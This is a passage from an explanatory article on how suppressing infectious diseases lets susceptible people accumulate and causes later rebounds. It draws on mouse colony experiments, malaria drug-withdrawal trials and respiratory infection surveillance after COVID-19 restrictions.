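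An imported case does not always start an outbreak. Let q be the chance that the chain of infections from one case dies out. If infected people recover at a constant rate, the next thing to happen is a recovery with probability 1/(1 + Rt), and otherwise a new infection, after which two chains have to die out instead of one. Hence

q = (1 + Rt q²)/(1 + Rt),

and when Rt is above 1 the solution is q = 1/Rt. After one year of complete suppression, when Rt on release is 1.07, an imported case has about a 6 percent chance of starting a lasting chain. After ten years the chance is 38 percent. In a place with few visitors, the early arrivals mostly fail while the susceptible pool goes on growing, so the one that finally succeeds can cause a larger outbreak. Frequent arrivals start outbreaks sooner and keep the pool small, which is why heavy importation prevented the divorce effect in the 2020 paper.

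Even a chain of infection that doesn't die out needs time to grow. With Rt at 1.07, infections double about every seven weeks, whereas after ten years of suppression, with Rt at 1.61, they double in less than six days. Officials who look for a rebound six months after a short programme may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the danger has passed. If they notice the growth early and restore control, they prevent the overshoot for now, but the susceptible hosts remain.

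### Ways of relaxing control

Suppose complete suppression has lasted ten years, so that 323,000 people are susceptible and the threshold is 200,000. A single stop leads to 210,000 infections. The first 123,000 bring the susceptible pool down to the threshold, and the other 87,000 happen after that. Control had averted 133,000 infections, so without these 87,000 there would be no cumulative overshoot.

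To try to avoid an overshoot, officials can relax control in stages that keep Rt only slightly above 1, so that infection uses up the excess of susceptible people at a moderate pace. The excess takes about a year to clear at ten times the usual number of infections, but nearly nine years at twice the usual number, almost as long as the suppression itself, because births keep adding susceptible people. Officials must also keep some restrictions until infection has fallen back near its endemic level. If they lift everything while infection is still ten times the usual level, the people already infected will infect enough others to push the susceptible pool roughly 27,000 below the threshold, which is enough to restore a small cumulative overshoot.

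The same idea appears in work on new epidemics, where everybody is susceptible at the start. Handel, Longini and Antia (2006), in *What is the best control strategy for multiple infectious disease outbreaks?*, considered a population that may face several outbreaks. (They use "overshoot" differently, to mean the fall of the susceptible pool below the threshold.) Fung, Antia and Handel (2012), in *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks*, explain the result for a community that can apply control only once. Very strong control stops the first outbreak but leaves enough susceptible people for an uncontrolled second one. The best control is weak enough, or late enough, for the first outbreak to end just as the susceptible pool reaches the threshold. With R0 = 2, an uncontrolled epidemic infects about 80 percent of people, and the ideal control limits this to 50 percent.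 If control prevents nearly every infection and then ends, about 80 percent of people are still infected, but later.

Fung and colleagues tested how well this works in an influenza model where R0 is 1.25 among adults and 2 among children. If the two groups never mix, the best date to begin control differs between them, but even slight mixing synchronizes the two epidemics, so one date suits both. A weak measure that lasts through the whole outbreak should start early, and a strong one should start at about the peak. A short measure should also start late, whatever its strength. Starting control once a given share of children had been infected was more reliable than starting on a fixed day. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2023) likewise found that in populations whose members differ, control of intermediate strength gives the smallest epidemic and avoids a second wave.

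All these forms of partial suppression build immunity by allowing infections. They make sense only if immunity lasts, control cannot be repeated, and no vaccine is likely to arrive in time. *Waning Immunity and the Second Wave* (Giannitsarou, Kissler and Toxvaerd, 2020) looks for the best distancing policy against COVID-19 in a model of the United States in which immunity fades. The optimal policy is to reduce contacts for half a year, relax distancing slightly, and then manage the endemic infection permanently. When immunity keeps fading, a single wave of infections cannot permanently remove the need for control.

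Immunizing people before release achieves the same reduction in susceptible hosts without the infections. A programme would have to immunize a share 1 − 1/Rt of susceptible people, where Rt is the value that release would otherwise produce. After ten years of suppression in the example, this is 38 percent, or 123,000 people. Without a test for susceptibility, the programme would have to vaccinate 38 percent of the whole population, about 380,000 people, and more if the vaccine sometimes fails.

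Timing treatment within the year can help slightly. Stopping just after the seasonal peak helps more as transmission becomes more seasonal, but stopping at the wrong time also does more harm. In the 2020 paper's seasonal SIR model, spreading twelve one-month treatments over several years did not solve the problem. Yearly treatment worked for a year and a half, but then outbreaks began to occur in what had been the off-season, and larger ones came every three years once the programme ended. Treating whenever infection reached a set level used up all twelve months within four years. A computer search for the best dates delayed each treatment for as long as the rules allowed. Hollingsworth and colleagues found the same trade-off between protection and a later divorce effect in their mosquito model.

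None of the three plans both protected people and avoided the effect, because none immunized the people it had spared. But the tests covered a narrow range of plans. For the directly transmitted infection, every treatment cut transmission by 90 percent for a whole month, and the search chose one starting date at a time. The search could not include weaker measures or a gradual ending, so the tests do not rule out a better way to end treatment.

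### Whether postponed infections still count as averted harm

An infection ten years from now may do less harm than one today, because treatment may have improved, or a vaccine may prevent it altogether. Counting infections alone can therefore make suppression look worse than it is. After one year of complete suppression, the rebound infects 1.94 people for every infection averted. If a new treatment has meanwhile halved the risk of dying from an infection, deaths come out about even. After ten years of suppression the ratio is 1.57, so a 36 percent reduction in risk is enough. A vaccine that arrives before suppression ends can prevent the excess infections. Hollingsworth and colleagues do not recommend abandoning existing programmes.

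But a programme can run out of money before a better treatment is available, and then the delay has achieved little. The better treatment must also reach patients at the peak of a rebound, when hospitals may be full. Some diseases are also more dangerous when caught later in life. Partial vaccination against rubella, for example, raises the average age of infection, so more women catch rubella during their childbearing years, when it can seriously harm an unborn child.

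The trade-off is harder when one measure affects two diseases. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carries both Zika and dengue, so emergency spraying against Zika also reduces immunity to dengue. Hollingsworth and colleagues suggest that officials may sometimes have to accept an epidemic of a well-publicized but less dangerous disease to preserve immunity to a worse one, though a sufficiently dangerous epidemic would still justify spraying. The decision depends on how much harm each infection does, so comparing total case numbers is not enough.

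### Measuring susceptibility before release

All these choices require an estimate of how many people are susceptible, which is hard to get from case counts during suppression. Hollingsworth and colleagues therefore ask programmes to monitor susceptibility as well as new infections. The most direct way is an antibody survey, which tests blood from a random sample of people for signs of past infection or vaccination. Multiplying the share of people without antibodies by R0 gives an estimate of Rt once suppression ends.

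A survey of 1,000 people works well when R0 is 5. If 323 have no antibodies, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and Rt on release lies between roughly 1.5 and 1.8. For measles, with an R0 of 18, the threshold is 5.6 percent, and near it the same survey could not distinguish an Rt of 0.8 from one of 1.2, so very contagious infections need much larger samples. Antibody tests are also an imperfect guide to protection, because antibodies may decline below the detectable level in people who remain immune, and people who test positive may be only partly protected.

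Without blood samples, researchers can reconstruct the susceptible pool from records. They start with an estimate of how many people were susceptible before control, add births each year, and subtract new infections and the deaths of susceptible people. Because surveillance misses many infections, they divide reported cases by the share of infections that doctors report, which they can estimate from the years before control. In the running example, 16,700 births a year should lead to about 13,300 infections a year, so 1,330 reported cases a year would mean that doctors reported about one infection in ten.

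Errors in case reporting during suppression matter less than errors about how long immunity lasts. If doctors report 1,000 cases over ten years and the reporting share is between 5 and 20 percent, the true number of infections is between 5,000 and 20,000, a range that changes Rt on release by less than 0.1. But if immunity fades after 60 years on average instead of lasting for life, the susceptible pool after ten years without transmission is about 427,000 rather than 323,000, and Rt on release is 2.1 rather than 1.6. Birth and case records from the suppression years would look the same either way, so only repeated tests of immunity could reveal the difference before control ends.

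## Controlled experiments: mouse colonies and malaria trials

Antibody surveys and case records give only estimates of how many people are susceptible. In a laboratory colony, researchers can set the supply of susceptible animals and count every death. A group in London did this with mice from about 1920 until the late 1930s, and described the method and results in *Experimental Epidemiology* (Greenwood, Hill and colleagues, 1936).

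To start an epidemic, the researchers housed infected mice with healthy ones. In one herd, they injected 25 mice with the bacterium that causes mouse typhoid and housed them with 50 others. They then added healthy mice to each colony at a fixed rate. Across the colonies infected with another bacterium, *Pasteurella muris*, this rate ranged from one mouse every three days to six a day. The added mice were adults, and the researchers adjusted the space to keep crowding constant as the colony grew or shrank. They also recorded how long uninfected mice lived under similar conditions, so they could distinguish deaths from the disease from other deaths.

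### What happened when additions continued or stopped

The disease continued as long as susceptible mice kept arriving, and *The Spread of Bacterial Infection. Some Characteristics of Long-continued Epidemics* (Topley, 1921) found no evidence of a limit to how long it could last. *Further study of herd mortality under epidemic conditions* (Greenwood, Newbold and colleagues, 1930) followed one herd for 488 days. The cage held only about 41 mice on an average day, but 549 lived in it at one time or another. Of these, 514 died, 366 of them from the infection under study.

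When Topley stopped adding mice, the epidemic subsided and some of the herd survived, but few of the survivors had escaped infection. He kept one herd isolated for 77 days after the last addition, then killed the 15 remaining mice. They had appeared healthy, but he recovered the epidemic bacteria from nine of them.

Much later, Anderson and May (1979), in *Population biology of infectious diseases*, showed that a simple model could account for the sizes of the colonies. It resembles the SIRS model, except that infected mice may die of the disease and newcomers arrive at a rate A instead of being born. If X mice are susceptible, each infected mouse infects βX others a day, and it remains infected for 1/(α + b + v) days on average, where α is the death rate from the disease, b the death rate from other causes and v the recovery rate. Each infection therefore replaces itself exactly when

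X = (α + b + v)/β.

Anderson and May's estimates of these rates for *Pasteurella* give a threshold of about 19 susceptible mice. The table applies the same estimates to the slowest and fastest rates of addition.

| Once the colony has settled | One mouse every three days | Six mice a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mice if there were no disease | 55 | 1,000 |
| Mice with the disease present | 26 | 214 |
| Susceptible mice | 19 | 19 |
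| Infected mice | 3 | 79 |
| Deaths from the disease per day | 0.2 | 4.7 |

The number of susceptible mice is the same in both columns. Adding mice faster causes more infections and deaths but doesn't enlarge the susceptible pool, because infection removes mice from it as fast as new ones arrive. An uninfected colony settles at A/b mice, and the infection can persist only if that number is more than 19, so the minimum rate of addition is 0.11 mice a day, or about one every nine days. Greenwood and colleagues had suggested that *Pasteurella* would always persist, but their slowest rate of addition was three times this minimum.

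Anderson and May estimated two of their model's rates by fitting it to the final sizes of the colonies. Without further adjustment, the model then reproduced quite well how two colonies had grown from 20 mice. This is good evidence for the threshold and for the way susceptible hosts accumulate, and the predictions of overshoot depend on both. It doesn't test the overshoot itself, because these colonies received mice at a steady rate and nobody suppressed the infection in them.

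Ectromelia, or mousepox, fits the SIR model more closely, because mice that recover from it seem to be immune for life. The researchers added three mice a day to their ectromelia colonies. From March to August 1932, one colony held steady at 225 to 254 mice, whereas Anderson and May's estimate of the natural death rate implies about 600 without the disease. In *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics. IV* (1937), Kermack and McKendrick calculated that about 132 of the mice had recovered. They couldn't tell from the records whether the rest were 34 susceptible and 74 infected, or 76 susceptible and 32 infected. If transmission had been blocked completely, three newcomers a day would have doubled the susceptible pool in about 12 days in the first case and about a month in the second. In the human example with R0 = 5, the same doubling takes about 17 years.

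Kermack and McKendrick also questioned Topley's conclusion that deaths from his bacterial infections came in regular waves. In the ectromelia colony the death rate peaked about every 20 days, but according to the theory any swings should have lasted 112 or 163 days and shrunk to an eighth of their size or less with each cycle. The peaks were probably chance, because in a random series about one reading in three is higher than both its neighbours. Each reading covered six days, so chance alone would produce a peak about every 18 days. A burst of deaths after some change in a small colony may therefore have nothing to do with the change.

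### Adding many susceptible mice at once

Among these experiments, two trials in Topley's (1922) *The Spread of Bacterial Infection. The Potential Infectivity of a Surviving Mouse-Population* come closest to the sudden release of a large susceptible pool. He took herds of mice that had been through an epidemic, left them alone until the deaths stopped, and then added a large batch of healthy mice.

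The larger trial began with an accidental outbreak among the laboratory's stock. Topley put 124 mice that were still alive into one cage, and 111 of them died within two months. Two others died by accident. The remaining 11 survived, and none of them died for more than five weeks. On 22 November he added 44 healthy mice. Only two mice died in the next six weeks, both from unknown causes. In mid-January an epidemic broke out, and 39 mice died in about a month. By the end of the experiment, 39 of the 44 newcomers had died, along with seven of the 11 survivors.

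In the other trial, Topley added 20 mice to five survivors. A serious outbreak began two months later, and all 25 eventually died. This result is harder to interpret because one bacterium caused most of the deaths in the first epidemic and a close relative caused most of those in the second.

Topley thought the long delay showed that the bacteria became more infectious and more virulent as they passed through the newcomers. He thought this also explained why the old survivors withstood the start of the new epidemic and began dying only after 24 newcomers had died. But even if the bacteria don't change, an infection that starts in one mouse and doubles every ten days takes 50 days to reach 32 mice. *The spread of bacterial infection*, a commentary on this work, reports that the research programme looked for changes in the infectious agents to match the epidemics and did not find them. It considers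 population size and the inflow of susceptible animals more important.

The late deaths of the survivors also have a simpler explanation. Their immunity was partial, and their exposure grew as more of their companions fell ill. *The Effect of Withdrawing Mice from an Infected Herd at Varying Intervals* (Greenwood, Hill and colleagues, 1939) compares the survival of mice exposed to different death rates in a herd with typhoid. Among mice that had already lived 30 days in the herd, those exposed to a low death rate in the last five of those days lived an average of 38 of the next 60 days, while those exposed to a high death rate lived only 22. The difference was nearly the same for newcomers, who lived 39 and 24 days. With ectromelia, however, the survival of long-established mice depended little on how many others were dying. Where immunity is only partial, then, adding susceptible hosts also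 endangers those that are already partly immune. In the 1939 experiment, 60 newcomers arrived every week and mortality seemed to peak at seven-day intervals, but Greenwood and colleagues considered this pattern only suggestive.

Neither of Topley's trials produced an overshoot. In the larger one, the first epidemic killed 90 percent of the mice in the cage, and the second killed 89 percent of the newcomers. The trial had no comparison cage in which 44 mice were added one at a time, so it can't show whether letting susceptible mice accumulate causes more deaths than adding them steadily. It does show that a herd with no deaths for weeks can still carry enough infection to start an epidemic, and that the epidemic may take nearly two months to appear.

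### Separating a herd and reuniting it

One of the group's experiments comes closer to testing a control measure that doesn't immunize. Early in an epidemic of mouse typhoid, Topley divided a herd into small isolated groups, and mortality dropped sharply. When he put the groups back together, the disease rebounded, but in the end fewer mice died than in a similar herd he had left undivided.

In a second experiment, Topley and a colleague divided herds at a later stage, which had much less effect. Mice in the divided and undivided herds died at the same rate for about three weeks, and mortality in the small groups fell only from about the 25th day. By then, most of the mice that would catch the infection probably already had it. In an earlier experiment, about four-fifths of mice were infected within 25 days of entering an infected herd. The 1939 experiment, in which researchers moved mice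 to single cages after set periods, gave somewhat lower figures: 34 percent infected after one week, 56 percent after two and 79 percent after five. It probably missed some infections, because the researchers tested the isolated animals' droppings only once a week.

These are a few scattered observations, as Greenwood and colleagues describe them, and they concern single epidemics. The successful division also came early, when most of the mice were presumably still susceptible. In such a new epidemic, the theory predicts that division would at worst postpone infections, not cause a cumulative overshoot. To look for a divorce effect, the researchers would have had to divide a colony where the disease had long been endemic, keep adding mice to the separate groups, and then reunite them, while keeping a second colony undivided for comparison.

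### Withdrawing malaria drugs from children

Malaria trials, by contrast, mostly measure what happens to an individual's immunity. People acquire immunity to malaria gradually, through repeated infections, and it protects them from illness better than from infection. A child who takes preventive drugs for several years has fewer infections, so may acquire less immunity and be more likely to fall ill after the drugs stop than a child of the same age who never took them.

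The best evidence on this question comes from rural villages in The Gambia. *Comparison of two strategies for control of malaria* tested two ways of protecting children aged three months to five years. In one, village health workers gave chloroquine to children who seemed to have malaria. In the other, they also gave every child Maloprim, a combination of two antimalarial drugs, once a fortnight. Treatment alone had no significant effect on deaths or illness from malaria. Adding Maloprim reduced deaths between the ages of one and four, both from all causes and from probable malaria. *Sustained protection against mortality and morbidity from malaria in rural Gambian children* found that children taking Maloprim were still protected three to four years into the programme.

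Children stopped taking the drugs at the age of five. *Mortality and morbidity from malaria after stopping malaria chemoprophylaxis* (Greenwood, David and colleagues, 1995) compared those who had received Maloprim with those who had received a placebo. In the five years after stopping, the Maloprim group were no more likely to die. In the first year, however, children who had taken Maloprim for several years had more attacks of clinical malaria than those who had taken the placebo. By the end of that year, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how many had parasites in their blood or an enlarged spleen, or in the proportion of red cells in their blood, which malaria lowers.

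Malaria attacks therefore rebounded in these children, but deaths did not detectably increase, although so few children died that a modest increase could have gone unnoticed. The reduction in deaths before the age of five, with no visible increase afterwards, suggests a net saving of lives. The children probably also had fewer attacks in total, but this is less certain. To cancel the benefit, the rebound would have had to cause as many extra attacks as the drug had prevented over four years. The two groups' blood and spleen measurements were similar a year after the drug was stopped, which suggests that much of the difference between them had gone by then.

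### Individual immunity and population immunity

Even a large rebound in such a trial would not confirm the epidemic models. The number of malaria attacks a child has depends on how often the child is infected and how likely each infection is to cause illness. When researchers assign children in the same area to a drug or a placebo, both groups are exposed to much the same mosquitoes. If the children who had taken the drug later had more malaria than the others, the most likely reason would therefore be that they had acquired less immunity of their own. *Randomised placebo-controlled trial of iron supplementation and malaria chemoprophylaxis* (Menendez and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial of this design in 832 infants born at one hospital in a part of Tanzania where malaria was very common. When the infants were two months old, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which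 received either a weekly antimalarial drug or a placebo, with or without iron.

The epidemic models overshoot only if that risk rises. When a whole population has lost immunity, everyone's exposure increases, including that of people who were never protected. A few hundred children who stop taking a drug will hardly alter transmission if they live among many thousands of older, partly immune neighbours. A trial could therefore find a strong rebound in individual children where there is no danger of an epidemic. It could also underestimate the rebound that would follow if a whole district lost its protection at once, since every child would then have weaker immunity and be infected more often.

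Researchers can vary population immunity directly in mouse colonies. In 1923 Topley and G. S. Wilson compared herds with different proportions of immunized mice. The higher the proportion at the start, the more slowly the epidemic developed and the fewer mice died. In an equivalent malaria experiment, researchers would protect some whole communities for years, choose at random which of them lose the protection, and count infections at every age. Uganda has stopped insecticide spraying across entire districts, which changes exposure for everyone there, but the districts were not randomly assigned, so a rise in cases may also have other causes, such as heavier rain.

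## Surveillance: respiratory infections after COVID-19 restrictions

From 2020 to 2022, governments closed schools, limited gatherings and cut travel to slow COVID-19. These restrictions reduced exposure across whole countries at once, which also suppressed many older infections that spread from person to person. The restrictions were non-immunizing controls, and lifting them tested the theory, as Hollingsworth and colleagues had expected. The test was untidy because most restrictions ended in stages and nearly every country had some. Any estimate of a cumulative overshoot therefore depends on a projection of what would have happened without the pandemic.

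### Predictions from 2020

Baker, Park and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics*, tried to predict the course of RSV and influenza in the United States. They began with the share of laboratory tests that were positive, since case counts would also fall if people avoided the doctor. In Florida and Texas, the decline in positive RSV tests matched a drop in transmission of about 20 percent. They then applied this drop, lasting six months or a year, to SIR-type models of RSV in more than 300 US counties and Mexican states.

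Even this modest reduction let enough susceptible people accumulate to cause large outbreaks, most likely peaking in the winter of 2021–2022. Longer restrictions generally led to larger outbreaks, but the seasons could change this. In New York County, six months of restrictions produced a large outbreak in a single winter, while a full year produced a longer, less intense one. In Florida, the simulated outbreaks tended to occur in summer. Baker and colleagues warned that the southern hemisphere might fare worse, because restrictions there coincided with the usual winter season.

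They were less sure about influenza. They assumed that immunity lasts 40 weeks on average and ignored differences between strains. In the model, six months of restrictions made little difference if the virus was highly transmissible. A year of restrictions brought the next epidemic forward into the summer, and a large outbreak followed in 2021 if the virus was less transmissible.

### The return of RSV

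Australia was among the first countries to see RSV return. Its RSV season normally peaks in mid-July, but in 2020 the winter epidemic never came. Eden, Sikazwe and colleagues (2022), in *Off-season RSV epidemics in Australia after easing of COVID-19 restrictions*, found that it arrived six to nine months late, with a considerably higher share of positive tests at its peak than in the three previous seasons. The share reached 26 percent in New South Wales in mid-November and 37 percent in Western Australia in December. In Victoria, where a second wave of COVID-19 had prolonged the restrictions, it reached 48 percent in early March 2021. (The Victorian figure comes from a single children's hospital, so it is not comparable with the other two.)

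The most detailed counts come from the children's hospital in Perth. Foley, Phuong and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the interseasonal resurgence of respiratory syncytial virus in Western Australia*, counted 327 RSV admissions there in December 2020, compared with 123 in July 2019, the peak month of the previous season. The median age of patients rose from 8.1 months in 2019 to 16.4 months in 2020. Between the two peak months, admissions per head roughly doubled among infants under one but rose sixfold among one-year-olds. An immunity gap would produce this pattern, because many children who would normally have caught RSV in their first winter were first exposed to it in their second year.

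More testing explains at most part of the increase. The hospital tested 63 percent of children admitted with wheezing in 2020, up from 26 percent in 2019. But testing had increased before the surge began, and from May to September 2020 only 2 of 307 tested children had RSV.

The calendar-year total was almost unchanged, at 454 admissions in 2019 and 445 in 2020, but the outbreak continued into 2021. A follow-up by Foley, Phuong and colleagues, *Examining the entire delayed respiratory syncytial virus season in Western Australia*, extended the count to the end of March 2021, which added 158 admissions. With the 417 in November and December, that makes about 575 admissions in five months, a quarter more than in all of 2019. So one year after restrictions began, Perth seems to have had a cumulative overshoot as well as a higher peak. The evidence is thin because it comes from one hospital and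 one comparison year, and the extra testing of wheezing children accounts for some of the excess. The overshoot was also probably brief. Eden and colleagues saw early signs that the following winter's season was smaller than usual in Western Australia and Victoria, as expected if the summer outbreak had already infected many of the susceptible children.

Western Australia's stay-at-home order lasted four weeks, and most local restrictions had ended by July 2020. *The Interseasonal Resurgence of Respiratory Syncytial Virus in Australian Children* (Foley, Yeoh and colleagues, 2021) dates the rise in Perth to late September, after cases had appeared in regional towns. A delay of about three months is plausible for an infection that has to grow again from very few cases. The state did not relax its border with the rest of Australia until November, so the virus probably came from within the state.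 Eden and colleagues found genetic evidence for this. Two lineages caused nearly all of the outbreaks they studied, and both had probably circulated undetected since about March 2020, while most other lineages vanished. Childcare centres had mostly stayed open, which may have helped the virus survive.

RSV itself may also have changed. The two new lineages carried new mutations, but the genetic tests did not establish that these made the virus spread more easily. *Reshaping Our Knowledge*, a 2023 review, still described the emergence of more transmissible or more virulent RSV strains as unproven.

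Large outbreaks followed in the northern hemisphere, as Baker and colleagues had predicted, though their predicted timing was less accurate. *Low levels of respiratory syncytial virus activity in Europe* reports that France and Iceland had delayed epidemics during the 2020–2021 season, with older patients than usual. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* reports that England had almost no RSV that winter, then an unprecedented surge in summer 2021 and a smaller season than expected in winter 2021–2022. Another large surge came early in winter 2022–2023 across the northern hemisphere. *Differential impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the epidemiological dynamics* attributes these outbreaks to a build-up of children who had never had RSV, and interprets the 2022–2023 surge as a sign that the virus had not yet returned to its old cycle.

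### Total infections in the United States

*Collateral effects of COVID-19 pandemic control on the US infectious disease landscape* (Brett and Rohani, 2025) is the broadest search for a cumulative overshoot. Brett and Rohani collected national surveillance reports of 24 diseases, not including RSV. For each disease in each state, they fitted a statistical model to about six years of reports before March 2020 and projected it forward as if the pandemic had never happened. They kept the 298 state-disease combinations for which the model passed a check against the data.

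Their main measure is the net impact, which compares all reports since the start of the pandemic with the projected total:

net impact = 100 × (reported total − projected total) ÷ projected total.

A net impact of zero corresponds to an RCI of 1, and a positive value to a divorce effect, at least in reported cases.

Brett and Rohani grouped the diseases by how similarly their weekly reports rose and fell from 2019 onwards, and the groups matched the routes of transmission. One group consists mostly of airborne infections, including influenza, whooping cough (pertussis), mumps and chickenpox. Another contains gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis. A third contains infections that don't depend on direct contact between people, such as those spread by ticks or contaminated food. Hepatitis A and rabies in animals fitted none of these groups.

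| Disease in New York State | Main route | Reports compared with projection, March–December 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A | Airborne | −81.5% | −90.5% to −69.7% |
| Pertussis | Airborne | −76.6% | −81.8% to −71.2% |
| Shigellosis (a bacterial gut infection) | Faecal–oral | −45.7% | −55.7% to −34.5% |
| Gonorrhoea | Sexual | −1.2% | −8.5% to +6.5% |

The gonorrhoea figure is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because New York's weekly reports are missing from early July to late November 2020. Influenza A was largely absent from the state until it returned suddenly in 2022, later than in the 2020 simulations. Pertussis and shigellosis recovered gradually. By the end of 2022, yearly reports of these three diseases were back within the projected range, but their cumulative totals, like that of gonorrhoea, were each still below projection at the end of 2023.

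Nationally, the median net impact was also below zero in all three transmission groups at the end of 2023. Brett and Rohani left influenza out of the airborne group here because its course was unusual. Influenza A rebounded above projection in some states, notably South Dakota, Hawaii and Nebraska, but its seasons were smaller than expected in others, including Michigan and Louisiana. The estimates are very uncertain, and their range extends above +400 percent. Influenza B was below projection at the start of 2024 in every state except Mississippi and South Carolina.

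They also tested whether differences in state policy explained the differences in net impact. In the 2021 results, only school closures had a clear association, and only with the airborne group. Judging by disease reports alone, they conclude that restrictions benefited health and did not lead to an excess of other infections.

### Whether the deficit refutes the divorce effect

These results are evidence against the idea that a large cumulative overshoot usually follows within four years of suppression. They are a weaker test of the theory itself, because many of the diseases do not meet its conditions. Gonorrhoea and chlamydia leave little lasting immunity, so they behave more like the SIS model, in which the cumulative total cannot overshoot. People who catch an infection from a tick rarely pass it on, so human immunity hardly affects its spread. Children normally gain immunity to most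 of the non-influenza airborne diseases in the data through vaccination, so preventing infections adds fewer people to the susceptible pool, although missed vaccinations may add others.

For influenza, the theory predicts that the rebound will infect fewer people than suppression spared. With immunity lasting 40 weeks, as Baker and colleagues assumed, the rebound can exceed that number under the equations for fading immunity only if suppression lasts less than about a year. Influenza A was largely absent from New York for about two years. By 2022, most of the people who escaped infection in 2020 would have been susceptible again even if they had been infected.

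The data probably end too soon to show any overshoot in pertussis. Brett and Rohani simulated several infections with a transmission model in which restrictions halve transmission at first and then gradually lose their effect. In their simulations, the net impact took one to two years to return to within 10 percent of zero for influenza and about four for pertussis. Four years from March 2020 is March 2024, three months after the period covered by the main results. Even then, the total would still be up to 10 percent below projection. In the simulation, the net impact then swings around zero in shrinking cycles, so any overshoot would come after that.

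New York had explosive outbreaks of pertussis in 2024, and the disease resurged elsewhere in the country in 2024 and 2025. These increases may or may not have offset the earlier deficit in cases. If a disease runs at a quarter of its normal level for two years and at its normal level for two more, its four-year total is 62.5 percent of normal, and the fifth year would have to be two and a half times as bad as usual to make up the difference. Brett and Rohani found in all of their simulations that the effects of the pandemic were unlikely to last beyond about six years, so from about 2026 it should be possible to tell whether most infections have made up their deficits.

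The projections are also open to doubt because they assume that trends from before 2020 would have continued. Reports of sexually transmitted infections had been rising, and the rise stopped in 2020 for reasons that Brett and Rohani could not explain. If it would have stopped anyway, much of the deficit in that group is an artefact. Changes in testing could distort the results in either direction. Laboratories now often test one sample for many infections at once, which raises the number of reports after the pandemic and makes a deficit harder to find. But people with mild symptoms may have stayed away from clinics in 2020, which would exaggerate the initial drop. The steady reports of sexually transmitted infections suggest that surveillance did not collapse overall, though it may have failed for particular diseases or states.

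A longer follow-up from Sweden, *Post-pandemic respiratory infections in children born during or before the COVID-19 pandemic*, compares children born in 2020 with earlier birth cohorts up to the age of four. In their first two years, the children born in 2020 had far fewer hospital admissions for influenza, RSV, pertussis and *Mycoplasma*. Between the ages of two and four, they had considerably more admissions for respiratory infections. Over all four years, RSV infections seem to have come later without becoming more numerous, and total admissions for lower-airway infections were lower than in earlier cohorts, although that category leaves out COVID-19. But two severe bacterial complications were substantially more frequent over the whole period: pus in the chest cavity, and invasive pneumococcal disease, in which a common bacterium enters the blood or other normally sterile parts of the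 body. These are among the most serious outcomes, and the cause of their cumulative overshoot is uncertain.

In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, where restrictions lasted through 2022, 19.1 percent of patients tested positive for influenza A in 2023–2025, up from 3.8 percent before the pandemic. *Shifts in acute respiratory pathogen epidemiology* (2026), which covers nearly 82,000 patients, found a similar rebound in *Mycoplasma*, whereas RSV had returned late or incompletely. The share of positive tests depends on which patients doctors test, so influenza infections may not have risen fivefold. The share also cannot show whether the later infections outnumbered those the city had avoided over three years.

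### A late rebound and a missing lineage

*Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes a usually mild form of pneumonia, took longer to return than RSV or influenza. In Denmark it normally causes a large outbreak every four or five years, but it was rare for about three years after March 2020. It also returned late in other parts of Europe, in Asia and in the United States. Nielsen, Park and colleagues fitted a seasonal SIRS model to Danish test results from 2010 to 2025 in *Complex multiannual cycles of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* (2025). They estimated an R0 of 1.8 and an average duration of immunity of 11 years.

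These two numbers explain much of the delay. With R0 = 1.8, infections grow only when more than 56 percent of the population is susceptible. If transmission stops completely for three years, fading immunity and births raise the susceptible share to only about two-thirds, so Rt is about 1.2 when restrictions end. Infections then grow slowly from a very low level. The model reproduces the Danish data well, including the rebound, without assuming that people's immune systems had changed, although the strength of the restrictions was among the quantities estimated from the same data.

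*Mycoplasma* is also a better candidate for a cumulative overshoot than most of the diseases in the US study, because three years of suppression is short compared with 11 years of immunity. By the earlier formulas, a sudden end to complete suppression would cause about 1.6 infections for each one averted. To test this, researchers would need to compare total infections since 2020 with the total over earlier periods of the same length. Each period would have to cover at least one full cycle, because a large outbreak after a gap of several years is normal for this infection. A disturbance may also change the cycle. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, a single shock when infection was rare could start five-year cycles in a population that had settled into yearly outbreaks.

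Influenza B had two main lineages before the pandemic, Victoria and Yamagata, but Yamagata has not come back. Nielsen and colleagues refer to its "apparent extinction". Suppression evidently reduced it to so few infections that its last chains of transmission died out. Yamagata might still exist, since the Australian RSV lineages also went undetected for months, but it has been missing for years. Brett and Rohani suggest that the loss of international travel may have suppressed influenza especially strongly, because its new variants normally spread from country to country.

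The disappearance of Yamagata may also account for part of the US deficit in influenza B, because influenza B includes both the Yamagata and Victoria lineages. But according to *The interactions of SARS-CoV-2 with co-circulating pathogens* (Wong, Barrero Guevara and colleagues, 2022), infection with either lineage briefly inhibits infection with the other, so Victoria may have gained slightly from Yamagata's disappearance.

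### The dispute over "immunity debt"

Many accounts of these rebounds use the term "immunity debt", which a group of French paediatricians introduced in May 2021. The term is disputed partly because it has two meanings. *Immunity Debt for Seasonal Influenza After the COVID‐19 Pandemic* uses it to mean that a population has become more vulnerable because fewer people have recently been exposed to an infection, which is close to an immunity gap. *Long COVID's Impact on Patients, Workers, & Society* uses it to mean that a lack of exposure weakened the immune system itself. That review rejects this idea and argues instead for "immune theft", the claim that COVID-19 damaged people's immunity and left them vulnerable to other infections.

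The evidence that people became more susceptible to RSV is reasonably good. The shift towards older children in Perth, France and Iceland is consistent with this, as is the estimated immunity gap in Lombardy. Blood samples also provide some direct evidence. *Pediatric Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations, 2017-2023* cites a decline in RSV immunity in 2020 among infants and women of childbearing age in British Columbia, and similar declines in 2020 and 2021 in a Dutch study of people aged 1 to 89. The women's results matter because newborns depend on antibodies from their mothers, and those antibodies decline considerably within 6 to 12 months of an infection.

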